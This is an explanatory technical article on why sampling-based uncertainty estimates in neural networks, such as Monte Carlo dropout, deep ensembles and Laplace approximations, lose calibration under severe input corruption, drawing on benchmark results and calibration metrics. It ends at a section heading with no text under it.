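# Why sampling-based uncertainty estimates in neural networks lose calibration under large input perturbations

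## How sampling produces an uncertainty estimate, and what calibration means

A neural network classifier turns an input, such as a photograph, into a list of probabilities, one for each answer it can give. The largest probability is the network's confidence. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. *A Comparison of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches in Deep Learning Components* (Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues, 2020) gives the example that out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.9, 90 should be right. Single networks are often miscalibrated, usually because they are overconfident, and sampling-based methods are among the main remedies. These methods run a network several times on the same question, change something at random between runs (the weights, the input or the sampled answer) and measure how much the results vary.

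Such estimates can work well on inputs that resemble the training data but fail when noise, blur, cloud or a faulty sensor heavily alters the input. A perturbation here is a change to the input that doesn't change the correct answer, and its severity is its strength on a graded scale. Under severe perturbation, confidence usually falls much less than accuracy, which leaves the model overconfident. Some methods become underconfident instead.

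Sampling is meant to address the overconfidence that a single network can show far from its training data. A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each answer and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) sketches a two-class problem in which a single fitted curve, extended well past the data, gives the first class a probability of 1. Other curves fit the same data about as well but take different values away from it. Averaging the probabilities from many such curves gives a much less certain answer, which better reflects the lack of data there.

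### Where the samples come from

Bayesian statistics supplies the standard recipe for this average. It starts with a prior distribution over the network's weights θ and updates it on the training data D. The result is the posterior, p(θ|D), which favours weights that explain the data well. The predictive distribution then averages over every possible network, in proportion to its posterior probability:

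p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, θ) p(θ|D) dθ

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network with millions of weights, so in practice an average over S samples takes its place:

p(y|x) ≈ (1/S) Σ p(y|x, θ_s), for s = 1 to S

If four samples give "cat" the probabilities 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.30, the predictive distribution gives it their mean, 0.75. Nearly all the methods below use this formula but differ in how they obtain the weights θ_s.

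Monte Carlo dropout draws its samples from a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units at each step to reduce overfitting. Gal and Ghahramani left it on at prediction time, ran the network repeatedly with a different random set of units switched off, and averaged the outputs. They also showed that dropout training amounts to fitting an approximate posterior in which random columns of the weight matrices are set to zero.

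A deep ensemble is several separately trained networks. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) recommend five networks, each with its own random starting weights and its own shuffling of the data. They train every network on the full dataset and average the networks' probabilities with equal weight. Training each one on a random resample instead made results worse, plausibly because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

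Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions and searches it for the member closest to the posterior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) gives each weight a learned mean μ and a learned standard deviation σ, and samples the weight as μ plus σ times Gaussian noise. Training adjusts μ and σ to minimise the divergence. Learning two values per weight doubles the number of parameters.

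The Laplace approximation places a Gaussian at the weights of a trained network and sets its covariance to the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Samples therefore vary more in directions where the loss is flat than in directions where it rises steeply. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues point out in *Laplace Redux* (2021) that this works even on a downloaded, pretrained network. The size of the full Hessian grows with the square of the number of weights, so practical versions simplify it or treat only the last layer as uncertain.

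*A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019) describes SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian), which samples a network's weights from a Gaussian. SWAG fits this Gaussian to weights recorded while training continues at a high constant learning rate.

Stochastic-gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) turns training itself into a sampler by adding noise. Its simplest form, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Cyclical Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Deep Learning*, take as a starting point, updates the weights by

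θ_k = θ_(k−1) − α_k ∇Ũ + √(2α_k) ε_k

where Ũ estimates the negative log posterior from a small batch of data, α_k is the step size and ε_k is fresh Gaussian noise. The gradient pulls the weights towards good solutions and the noise keeps them moving. If the step sizes shrink on a suitable schedule, the weights visited along the way follow the posterior in the limit of infinite time.

Sampling methods can also vary things other than the weights. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) counts test-time augmentation among the main approaches. This method keeps the weights fixed and runs the network on several altered copies of the input. With a language model, one can keep both the weights and the prompt fixed, sample several answers and compare them, often after grouping those with the same meaning.

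### Two errors that look alike

A sampled average can be inaccurate because the number of samples, S, is too small. Its standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of S for independent samples. If the probability that individual samples give to some answer has a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is about 0.09 with 5 samples and 0.02 with 100. Using few samples also makes the result overconfident on average, because random fluctuations tend to raise the probability of whichever answer ends up ranked first. Successive samples from a Markov chain resemble one another, so the effective number of samples is lower than S.

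More computing power can make the error from finite sampling negligible, but it does not reduce the error from sampling the wrong distribution. As the number of samples S grows, the average converges to the value implied by the distribution the method actually samples, which may be far from the posterior. Zhang and colleagues write the total error as R = B² + V, where B is the bias and V is the variance from finite sampling. For their own sampler, with initial step size α₀ and K steps, they bound the bias by a term of order 1/(α₀K) plus a term of order α₀. Increasing K shrinks the first term but does not change the second.

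Monte Carlo dropout can produce biased uncertainty estimates. *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, 2025) compares it with two Bayesian references, a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions) and a small Bayesian network with MCMC-sampled weights. The training data came from a known curve on the range −1.3 to 1.3, with no points between −0.5 and 0.5. Both references had narrow 95% intervals near the data and wide ones in the gap and beyond the edges. The dropout intervals were roughly the same width everywhere, whether the training set had 15, 50 or 150 points. In a two-dimensional version with 10,000 training points, the dropout network made large errors inside an unsampled hole, but its variance was as low there as outside.

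More dropout passes would only give a smoother estimate of the same flat band. Training the network from several random starts and pooling the predictions did widen the intervals where data were missing. The experiment is small (two hidden layers of 32 units in the one-dimensional case, one dropout rate), and the paper does not go as far as rejecting the method. Gal and Ghahramani, using far wider networks on atmospheric carbon dioxide records, had found that dropout did indicate uncertainty at a point far beyond the data. So dropout probably does not always produce a flat band, but a user cannot count on the band widening where data are missing.

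Bias can also make a method too uncertain. The Laplace approximation's Gaussian can place probability mass where the posterior is low, according to *Riemannian Laplace approximations for Bayesian neural networks* (2023), and *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) describes severe underfitting as a known consequence. Daxberger and colleagues report that plain sampling can perform poorly with the usual simplified Hessians, and they discuss linearising the network as the fix.

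Lakshminarayanan and colleagues note that even exact Bayesian averaging carries no guarantee when the test data come from a different domain than the training data. No sampler can solve this problem, because the posterior is the right summary of the training data under the model's assumptions, and images from a foggy camera may violate those assumptions.

### Splitting the uncertainty

Two predictive distributions can be identical and still have very different samples behind them. The standard tool for telling them apart is entropy, H[p] = −Σ p_c log p_c, summed over the possible answers c. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 when one answer has all the probability and 1 bit when two answers are equally likely. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, give the usual decomposition, here with p̄ for the average of the samples p_s:

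H[p̄] = (1/S) Σ H[p_s] + (H[p̄] − (1/S) Σ H[p_s])

The left side is total uncertainty. The first term on the right, the mean entropy of the individual samples, stands for aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data. The bracketed difference equals the mutual information between the answer and the weights. It stands for epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the right model.

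If two samples each give two classes probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, the total entropy is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one sample gives 0.99 and 0.01 and the other gives 0.01 and 0.99, the average is still 0.5 and 0.5 and the total is still 1 bit, but each sample alone has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the other 0.92 bits are epistemic. If both samples give 0.99 to the same wrong class, the total entropy is 0.08 bits and the epistemic part is zero, so the decomposition can't be used to detect an error that all the samples share.

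The difference can also be small when samples do disagree. Gillis and Trappenberg cite work by Wimmer and colleagues showing that the difference underestimates epistemic uncertainty when the samples are spread out but distinct. For example, the three-class samples (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) have different most likely classes, yet the epistemic part is only about 0.10 bits out of a total of 1.58. Gillis and Trappenberg also treat the split as a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as aleatoric under one choice of model and epistemic under another. The split is simpler for regression, where the output is a number. The aleatoric part is the mean of the samples' variances, and the epistemic part is the variance of their means.

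### Measuring calibration

The most common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts N predictions into groups (bins) of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, acc(b) is the fraction of them that are correct, and conf(b) is their mean confidence. For example, a hypothetical network might be tested on 100 images, first clean and then perturbed.

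| Images | Predictions | Confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60 | 0.90 | 54 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Clean | 40 | 0.60 | 24 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Perturbed | 60 | 0.85 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Perturbed | 40 | 0.55 | 14 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The ECE is 0 on the clean images and 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.23 on the perturbed ones. Uncertainty did rise, since mean confidence fell from 0.78 to 0.73, but accuracy fell much further, from 0.78 to 0.50. This network would pass a test that checks only whether uncertainty rises on perturbed images, yet anyone who relied on its stated confidence for those images would be wrong far more often than expected.

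ECE ignores how informative the predictions are. A network that gave every clean image a confidence of 0.78 would also have an ECE of 0, although nobody could use it to tell the safe predictions from the doubtful ones. In technical terms, ECE is not a proper scoring rule. A proper scoring rule, as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues define it, gives its best expected score to the true probabilities and to nothing else. Two proper rules are in wide use. The Brier score is the mean squared distance between the stated probabilities and the truth:

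BS = (1/N) Σ_n (1/K) Σ_k (p_nk − t_nk)²

where K is the number of classes, p_nk is the probability of class k for input n, and t_nk is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Lower is better. Some papers leave out the factor 1/K, which makes their scores K times larger. The log-likelihood is the mean log probability of the correct answers,

LL = (1/N) Σ_n log p(y_n|x_n)

and higher is better. Many papers report its negative, the NLL.

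If the invented task has only two classes, the Brier score rises from 0.15 on the clean images to 0.29 on the perturbed ones, and the NLL (with natural logarithms) rises from 0.46 to 0.81. The constant forecast of 0.78 has a Brier score of 0.17 on the clean images, so the Brier score does penalise its lack of information. Neither the Brier score nor the NLL shows why a score is bad. About 0.05 of the Brier score's 0.14 rise is miscalibration. The rest occurs because the perturbed images are harder to classify, and it would remain even with perfect calibration. The two scores also weight errors differently. Lowering the probability of the correct answer from 0.01 to 0.0001 barely changes the Brier score but doubles that prediction's NLL, and assigning probability zero to even one correct answer makes the NLL infinite.

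Besides its conceptual weakness, the binned ECE can understate or overstate miscalibration for statistical reasons. Opposite errors inside a bin cancel, so if half the predictions in it are overconfident by 0.1 and half are underconfident by 0.1, the bin shows no gap. Random variation can also produce a gap where there is no miscalibration, because accuracy in a small group rarely matches its expected value. A perfectly calibrated network with the 60 and 40 clean predictions above would have an average ECE of about 0.04 over repeated test sets of that size.

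Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration*, studied how well calibration error can be estimated for classifiers with two classes. Without assumptions about how accuracy varies with confidence, no estimator is reliable, even with unlimited data. They tested the binned ECE on four synthetic problems with known answers. It was very competitive on three, but on the fourth its error stayed large however much data they added. Their own method comes with a guarantee but needs about 10 million samples to certify the calibration error to within roughly 0.01 to 0.02, far more than the usual test sets contain. They also cite a simulation study by Dieye and colleagues that found log-loss and the Brier score to be better proxies for calibration than a binned ECE. These doubts matter most when two methods differ by only a percentage point or two. A gap as large as the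 0.23 above is harder to attribute to binning, and it is more convincing still if the Brier score and NLL also get worse.

### Perturbed inputs and unknown classes

Research on uncertainty often uses the term "distribution shift" for two situations that call for different tests. Gawlikowski and colleagues list changing conditions (light, temperature, plants after rain or drought) and sensor noise among the sources of uncertainty, and separately list inputs that do not belong to the task, such as a bird shown to a network trained only on cats and dogs. The network can still classify a blurred cat correctly, so a test can check whether its confidence matches its accuracy. Every answer it can give for the bird is wrong, so its accuracy there is zero by construction, and the useful question is whether a high uncertainty score distinguishes the bird from the cats and dogs.

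Benchmarks are divided in the same way. Gillis and Trappenberg describe corruption suites such as ImageNet-C, which apply noise, blur and similar damage to familiar images at increasing severity. They also describe out-of-distribution tests, which pair one dataset with another, for instance CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object) with SVHN (house numbers). A method that does well on one kind of test may do badly on the other. For example, it could rank house numbers as more uncertain than photographs and still assign 0.85 confidence to blurred photographs that it classifies correctly 60% of the time.

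The distinction between corrupted inputs and inputs from unknown classes becomes less clear when the corruption is extreme. Gawlikowski and colleagues acknowledge that an input from an unknown class may have the same practical effect as a completely failed sensor. With enough noise, a cat is no longer visible in its photograph, and the label "cat" describes only what the camera was pointed at. Calibration still has a definite target in that case. If a calibrated network were shown pure static on a task with ten equally common classes, it would give its best guess a probability of about 0.1.

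## How calibration error grows with the strength of the perturbation

McClure and Kriegeskorte (2016) ran an early test of sampled uncertainty on damaged images in *Representation of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks Through Sampling*. They trained networks on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, then added Gaussian noise with standard deviations from 0 to 5 to the test images. Some networks used random masks only in training, while others also used them at prediction time and averaged 100 samples. The masks acted either on whole units, as in Monte Carlo dropout, or on individual connections.

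On clean digits, sampling at prediction time barely changed accuracy. A fully connected network with ordinary dropout had an error rate of 1.45% without sampling and 1.42% with it. As the noise grew, the sampled predictions spread probability over more digits. Fully connected networks that sampled were better calibrated at every noise level than those that didn't, as measured by the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, not ECE. Without sampling, the networks were overconfident in high-probability predictions and underconfident in low-probability ones. Convolutional networks behaved similarly.

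Sampling therefore did better than a single pass on noisy digits. The experiment did not establish how much miscalibration remains on harder images or whether other sampling methods do better, and the digit results turned out to predict both poorly.

### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) addressed both questions in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, a benchmark whose protocol researchers still follow. They compared a single network with six alternatives: temperature scaling (which divides the logits by one number fitted on clean held-out data), Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles of 10 networks, variational inference, and versions of dropout and variational inference that randomise only the last layer.

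The image tests used MNIST digits, rotated or shifted sideways, and photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They applied 16 kinds of corruption to the photographs, at five severities each. Another test used the Criteo advertising dataset, which has 37 million records and a yes-or-no outcome to predict. Its perturbation replaced categorical features with random tokens, and the probability of replacement set the severity. On the photographs and the advertising data, the methods with random weights averaged predictions from 128 samples per input. Text and genomics tests measured the detection of unknown classes rather than calibration on familiar ones, because their changed inputs came from topics or bacteria outside the training classes.

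Accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates both got worse as the shift increased, for every method. On MNIST, variational inference had the lowest accuracy on clean digits but by far the best Brier score on strongly rotated or shifted ones. It also had the lowest confidence overall, which plausibly explains both results, because a method that is too cautious on clean inputs looks better once its accuracy drops to match its confidence. The rotation test is flawed near 180 degrees, where a 6 becomes a 9. The MNIST ranking also did not hold on other datasets. Ovadia and colleagues could not get variational inference to work well on ImageNet, and their Criteo version did badly at every severity.

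The benchmark's appendix summarises ECE over all corrupted variants of each dataset. Each cell below gives the lower quartile, median and upper quartile, so a quarter of the variants had an ECE above the last number.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Criteo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.057 / 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.057 / 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.041 / 0.097 / 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 / 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.031 / 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.055 / 0.113 / 0.149 |
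| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 / 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.017 / 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.043 / 0.085 / 0.116 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.031 / 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.022 / 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.044 / 0.100 / 0.141 |
| Variational inference | 0.029 / 0.064 / 0.187 | none | 0.254 / 0.254 / 0.254 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.069 / 0.136 / 0.292 | 0.034 / 0.071 / 0.123 | 0.052 / 0.100 / 0.136 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.058 / 0.135 / 0.275 | 0.065 / 0.106 / 0.148 | 0.066 / 0.127 / 0.162 |

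On CIFAR-10, a mild test can make dropout look as well calibrated as an ensemble. Dropout's median ECE is 0.034, slightly better than the ensemble's 0.037. At the upper quartile, dropout's ECE is 0.174, five times its median, while the ensemble's is only three times its median. These quartiles rank the variants by ECE, not by severity, but the benchmark's plots by severity show the same pattern. The methods have similarly low errors under weak corruption, and the ensembles' errors grow more slowly as the corruption gets stronger.

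On ImageNet, upper-quartile ECE ranks the methods in the same order (0.164 for a single network, 0.109 for dropout and 0.053 for ensembles), but dropout has the worst median Brier score, at 0.754 compared with 0.733 for the single network and 0.667 for the ensemble. (These scores leave out the factor 1/K.) Dropout's confidence matched its accuracy better than the single network's did, but its predictions were less useful overall. On CIFAR-10, the upper-quartile Brier scores (0.747 for the single network, 0.633 for dropout and 0.572 for ensembles) give the same order as ECE.

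On the Criteo data, ensembles lose their advantage in ECE. Their upper-quartile ECE is 0.141, compared with 0.135 for a single network and 0.116 for dropout. Their upper-quartile NLL is still lower than a single network's, at 0.608 compared with 0.986, and they also do better on the calibration component of the Brier score over most of the range. The ensembles probably made fewer of the extremely confident mistakes that dominate the NLL, while their typical confidence was off by about as much as a single network's. Dropout also overtook them on the Brier score once the test replaced more than 60% of the categorical values. The common summary that ensembles are the most robust method is therefore fair for corrupted photographs, but not in general.

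On CIFAR-10, the two methods that randomise only the last layer were about as badly calibrated as a single network, even though each used 128 samples.

### Why more samples don't close the gap

Ovadia and colleagues also varied the number of samples and measured the Brier score on photographs with increasing Gaussian blur. On CIFAR-10, dropout and variational inference improved with more samples, but gained little beyond about five. Ensembles on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet improved with up to 50 networks, but five networks gave most of the benefit. Extra samples made hardly any difference for the last-layer methods, probably because the samples were so similar.

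This suggests that most of the remaining error is bias from sampling the wrong distribution. The dropout figures in the table already use 128 samples, and a quarter of the CIFAR-10 variants still have an ECE above 0.174. With that many samples, the average has nearly converged, but to a value that is too confident. An ensemble's average also converges, to the mean over all the networks that training might produce from random starts, but those networks won't necessarily disagree about a blurred photograph as often as they are wrong about it.

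This evidence is limited because the Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy, and the sample-count test used blur as its only corruption. Practitioners who use two or three dropout passes could still benefit from more, but adding another 500 to an existing 50 probably won't correct the model's confidence on badly corrupted images.

The ensembles' advantage does not appear to come from size alone. An ensemble of 10 networks has 10 times the weights of one, so Ovadia and colleagues also trained single and dropout networks with twice as many filters. These larger networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated under medium or strong corruption. The test is limited, however, because doubling the filters does not match the ensemble's full size.

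### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments allow a cleaner comparison between undamaged and corrupted images. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted version of the dataset, at severity 5 only. David (2025), in *Tubular Low-Rank Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks*, used CIFAR-100 and averaged the corrupted results over 19 corruption types and all five severities. The table gives the ECE on each dataset for the methods that both papers tested.

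| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C, severity 5 | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100-C, all severities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.034 | 0.323 | 0.096 | 0.234 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.251 | 0.048 | 0.172 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.114 |

The ensemble keeps its lead in every column, but on CIFAR-10 its ECE grows almost thirtyfold, to 0.206 at severity 5, and its accuracy falls from 0.952 to 0.575. If the miscalibration at severity 5 is all overconfidence, mean confidence there is 0.575 + 0.206, or about 0.78, compared with about 0.95 on clean images. Confidence would then have fallen by about 0.17 while accuracy fell by 0.38.

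Part of this growth occurs because accuracy falls, which leaves more room for overconfidence. A network that is right 95% of the time can be overconfident by at most 5 percentage points on average, whereas one that is right 57% of the time can be overconfident by up to 43. Dividing the error rate implied by a network's confidence by its actual error rate gives a fairer comparison, and calibration still deteriorates by this measure. On clean images, the ensemble's actual error rate was 4.8% and its confidence implied a rate of at least 4.1%, a ratio of at least 85%. At severity 5, the actual rate was 42.5% and the implied rate was about 22%, a ratio of roughly half. The ratio fell from about two thirds to two fifths for dropout, and from about two fifths to one quarter for a single network.

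At severity 5, dropout and the ensemble were almost equally accurate (0.578 and 0.575), so the ensemble was better calibrated because it was less confident. BatchEnsemble, a less compute-intensive method whose members share most of their weights and end up nearly identical, had an ECE of 0.308, close to the single network's 0.323.

David also tested a new method that draws weight samples around a single trained network, in directions chosen by the curvature of the loss. It had the lowest ECE on clean CIFAR-100, 0.013, ahead of the ensemble. On the corrupted images its ECE was 0.118, slightly worse than the ensemble's 0.114 and level with a single network with temperature scaling. A simplified form of SWAG did no better than the single network in either setting. Ovadia and colleagues had warned that better calibration on clean test data does not usually carry over to shifted data, and this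 is still true of methods developed since then.

Two of the clean CIFAR-100 results ran in the opposite direction. Last-layer Laplace approximations had an ECE of 0.262 in their plain form and 0.368 in their linearised form, although the accuracy of both was close to the single network's. The linearised form was right on 73.9% of images, so overconfidence could contribute at most 0.261 of its ECE, and at least 0.107 must come from underconfidence. The corruption comparison omits both methods, so it is unclear whether their lower confidence would have helped there, as it did for variational inference on rotated digits.

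The ranking of methods is less consistent for sound recordings. In *The Vote Hides the Failure*, Ladislaus, Olatunji and Buol (2026) rebuilt two published systems that detect heart murmurs, a convolutional network (HMS-Net) and a recurrent one (BiLSTM). They added white, pink and uniform noise at four strengths each, the strongest equal in power to the signal, and salt-and-pepper noise that corrupted 1% to 10% of the signal. Ensembles had a lower mean ECE than dropout for HMS-Net (0.314 against 0.328) but a higher one for BiLSTM (0.222 against 0.210). Neither order reversed at any noise type or severity.

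The consistency is unlikely to be pure chance, but the design does not show that architecture is the cause. HMS-Net originally had no dropout and was given a single dropout layer just before the final layer, a setup similar to the last-layer dropout that did so poorly on CIFAR-10. The ensembles had only four members, each from a different cross-validation fold, whereas Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend training every member on the full training set. The two systems also process recordings differently, which made the effective noise weaker for BiLSTM and stronger for HMS-Net. The differences between methods (0.014 and 0.012) are small compared with the errors. ECE was above 0.2 in all four cases, so choosing the better method would not have made the confidence trustworthy.

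### How often intervals and sets contain the truth

When a network predicts a number rather than a class, researchers usually test calibration by measuring coverage, the fraction of cases in which the true value lies inside a stated interval. A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. High coverage is easy to achieve with very wide intervals, so researchers also report the width.

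Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2020), in *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*, measured how often 95% prediction intervals contained the true value on nine regression datasets with unperturbed inputs. Coverage averaged about 96% for variational inference, but only about 63% for ensembles of 40 networks and 60% for dropout, with large differences between datasets. On data from a power plant, ensembles covered 40% and dropout 43%. Part of the shortfall is probably because the intervals ran from the 2.5% to the 97.5% quantile of the sampled predictions, which captures disagreement among the networks but leaves out the noise in the measured values. Still, a user who reads the spread of an ensemble as a 95% interval can be badly wrong even when the input is unperturbed.

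The same study did test corrupted images, using prediction sets instead of intervals. A 95% prediction set is the smallest group of classes whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. The table shows coverage on clean and corrupted images, with the mean number of classes per set in brackets. Coverage on corrupted images is averaged over 16 corruptions and five severities.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, corrupted |
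|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 96.4% (1.3) | 82.3% (1.8) | 95.3% (11) | 85.3% (81) |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 98.7% (1.6) | 88.6% (2.3) | 96.1% (13) | 85.8% (88) |
| Deep ensemble | 99.2% (1.5) | 91.1% (2.4) | 97.0% (13) | 92.3% (105) |

The prediction sets grow as the perturbation gets stronger, about eightfold for the ensemble on ImageNet, but not enough to maintain coverage. Rotated digits are a harsher case. Averaged over all rotations, ensemble sets contained the correct digit 52% of the time and held about 2.1 digits each. Sets from variational inference contained it 71% of the time, but they held about 4.9 of the ten digits.

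Kompa and colleagues calculated these figures from the predictions that Ovadia and colleagues had published, so they are a reanalysis of the 2019 benchmark, not a replication. ECE depends only on the top answer, while these figures also account for whether the correct class is among the runners-up in the prediction set. Under corruption, the prediction sets omit the correct class more often than the stated 5%.

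In a regression study from fluid dynamics, *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*, Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to reproduce a known formula for turbulent flow. They trained the networks on only one part of the input range and tested them on all of it. This is extrapolation rather than a perturbation in the strict sense, because the correct answer changes with the input. The ensemble's typical error was about 80 times as large as when it was trained on the full range.

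Miscalibration area compares actual with nominal coverage at every level from 0% to 100%, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is the worst possible score. In two experiments, ensembles scored 0.138 and 0.116, variational inference 0.111 and 0.127, and dropout 0.485 and 0.439. Dropout's intervals almost never contained the true value. These scores are weak evidence about dropout in general, because the reported dropout rate was 0.1%. At that rate, about 96% of passes through a network with 40 hidden units would switch off none of them, so the samples had almost no chance to differ.

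The better methods were also miscalibrated in places. The ensemble was overconfident at the border of the training data, although it located the largest errors better than the other methods did. A Gaussian process made smaller errors than the ensemble in both experiments but had worse miscalibration areas (0.363 and 0.289), which the study attributes partly to underconfidence where its errors were small. Neither study measured the coverage of regression intervals at increasing levels of noise or sensor damage, so the claim that coverage falls with severity rests on analogy with the image results.

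### Whether a rise in ECE is always a failure

Gopal (2021) argues in *Why Calibration Error Is Wrong Given Model Uncertainty* that ECE is the wrong test for any method that averages over several possible models. Suppose two models of the world are equally plausible, and a network's answers on blurred photographs are right 90% of the time under one and 50% under the other. The sensible confidence is the average, 70%. But only one of the models is correct, so accuracy will be either 90% or 50%, and the ECE will be 0.2 in both cases. More test images will not shrink this error, because it comes from uncertainty about which model is right.

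Gopal uses normal distributions to show that a correct model can still have a calibration error. Let an unknown mean θ follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let each observation follow a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1. The predictive distribution then has mean 0 and variance 2, and it places half of its probability below zero. If the true θ is 0.5, only 31% of observations fall below zero, however many one collects. An incorrect model can also have no calibration error. If the data came from the distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, the error would vanish, even though no single value of θ could have produced such data.

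The proposed replacement is a posterior predictive check. It picks one network from the ensemble at random, draws a simulated label for every test image from that network's probabilities, and calculates the whole ensemble's ECE against the simulated labels. Repeating this many times gives the range of ECE values to expect if one of the sampled networks were the true model. The method passes if the real ECE lies within that range. For dropout, applying one random mask gives the single network.

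Gopal recalibrated the CIFAR-10 models from the 2019 benchmark on part of the clean test set, then applied this check to them with 19 corruptions at each severity. The table gives the number of corruptions on which each method passed the ECE check.

| Method | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 19 | 18 | 17 | 16 | 14 |
| Deep ensemble | 18 | 15 | 15 | 14 | 7 |
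| Deep ensemble, new random member for each image | 16 | 13 | 9 | 4 | 2 |

Drawing a new network for each image makes the errors independent, as the usual reading of ECE assumes. Under that assumption, the last row shows that the ensemble fails in nearly every case at severity 5. Drawing one network for all the images removes many of these failures. Some growth in ECE under mild and moderate corruption is therefore compatible with the spread already in the ensemble.

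Sampling helps calibration less as the corruption gets stronger. At severity 5, the ensemble's expected calibration error (ECE) exceeded the limit set by its members' disagreement on 12 of the 19 corruptions. Under shot noise, a grainy kind of image noise, the ensemble failed this test from severity 2 and dropout failed it from severity 3.

Dropout's 14 passes look better than they are, because a method fails only if its real ECE lies outside the whole range of simulated values. Under impulse noise at severities 4 and 5, dropout passed even though its real ECE was higher than 98% of the simulated values. Both cases would have failed under the stricter rule that Gopal used for tabular data in the same paper, which requires the real value to lie within the central 95% of the simulated values.

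A similar check on accuracy shows the direction of the errors. If dropout's spread fairly represented the possible outcomes, its real accuracy should sometimes fall near the top of the simulated range and sometimes near the bottom. At severity 5, its real accuracy was lower than about 96% or more of the simulated values for shot noise, impulse noise, JPEG compression, zoom blur, defocus blur, pixelation and spatter. Of the corruptions named here, only altered colour saturation gave a real accuracy near the middle of the range. These results are not independent, since the same masks produced all of them, but so many low values look much more like systematic overconfidence than bad luck.

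A practical problem would also remain even if every check passed, because the intervals could still miss more often than stated. On the power plant data, Gopal found that dropout's nominal 95% intervals contained the truth only 59% of the time, yet dropout passed the coverage check in all 20 repetitions, under the stricter rule. Passing may be a fair defence of the model as Bayesian reasoning, but it does not help an operator who planned for one miss in 20 and got about eight. Gopal accepts that low calibration error can remain a goal, as accuracy does, and it seems a necessary one for anyone who has to act on a stated probability.

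## What averaging over weights does as an input moves away from the training data

The confidence of the averaged prediction falls too slowly as images become more corrupted, and drawing more samples barely helps. This is partly because that confidence depends on the ratio of the sampled logits' mean to their spread, and a perturbation changes both. If the mean grows as fast as the spread, the averaged prediction stays confident however far the input moves, but if only the spread grows, it becomes uncertain, sometimes about images that are still easy to recognise.

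### One network far from its data

Many image classifiers apply a ReLU (rectified linear unit) after each layer, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Nearly everything else in such a network is linear, so as long as the same units stay active (have nonzero output), the whole network computes f(x) = Vx + a for some fixed matrix V and vector a. Other patterns of active units give other values of V and a. The patterns divide the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, with one linear function in each.

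Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that this makes the network's confidence tend to 1 as an input x is multiplied by a growing number α. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the scaled input eventually stays in one. There, the logit of class k is α(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k is the k-th row of V. The gap between the largest logit and every other one grows in proportion to α, so the softmax probability of the class with the largest logit tends to 1. The proof needs only that no two rows of V are identical, which is a very weak condition for a trained network.

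Adding a fixed noise pattern to an image at increasing strength also moves the input along a straight line, so confidence again tends to 1 for almost any pattern. The predicted class eventually depends almost entirely on the noise.

Temperature scaling cannot prevent this, because the rescaled logits still grow without limit. Hein and colleagues also showed that the problem is specific to the architecture. Networks built from radial basis functions, which respond only to inputs near stored training points, give all classes almost equal probability far from the data.

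### The average of many networks

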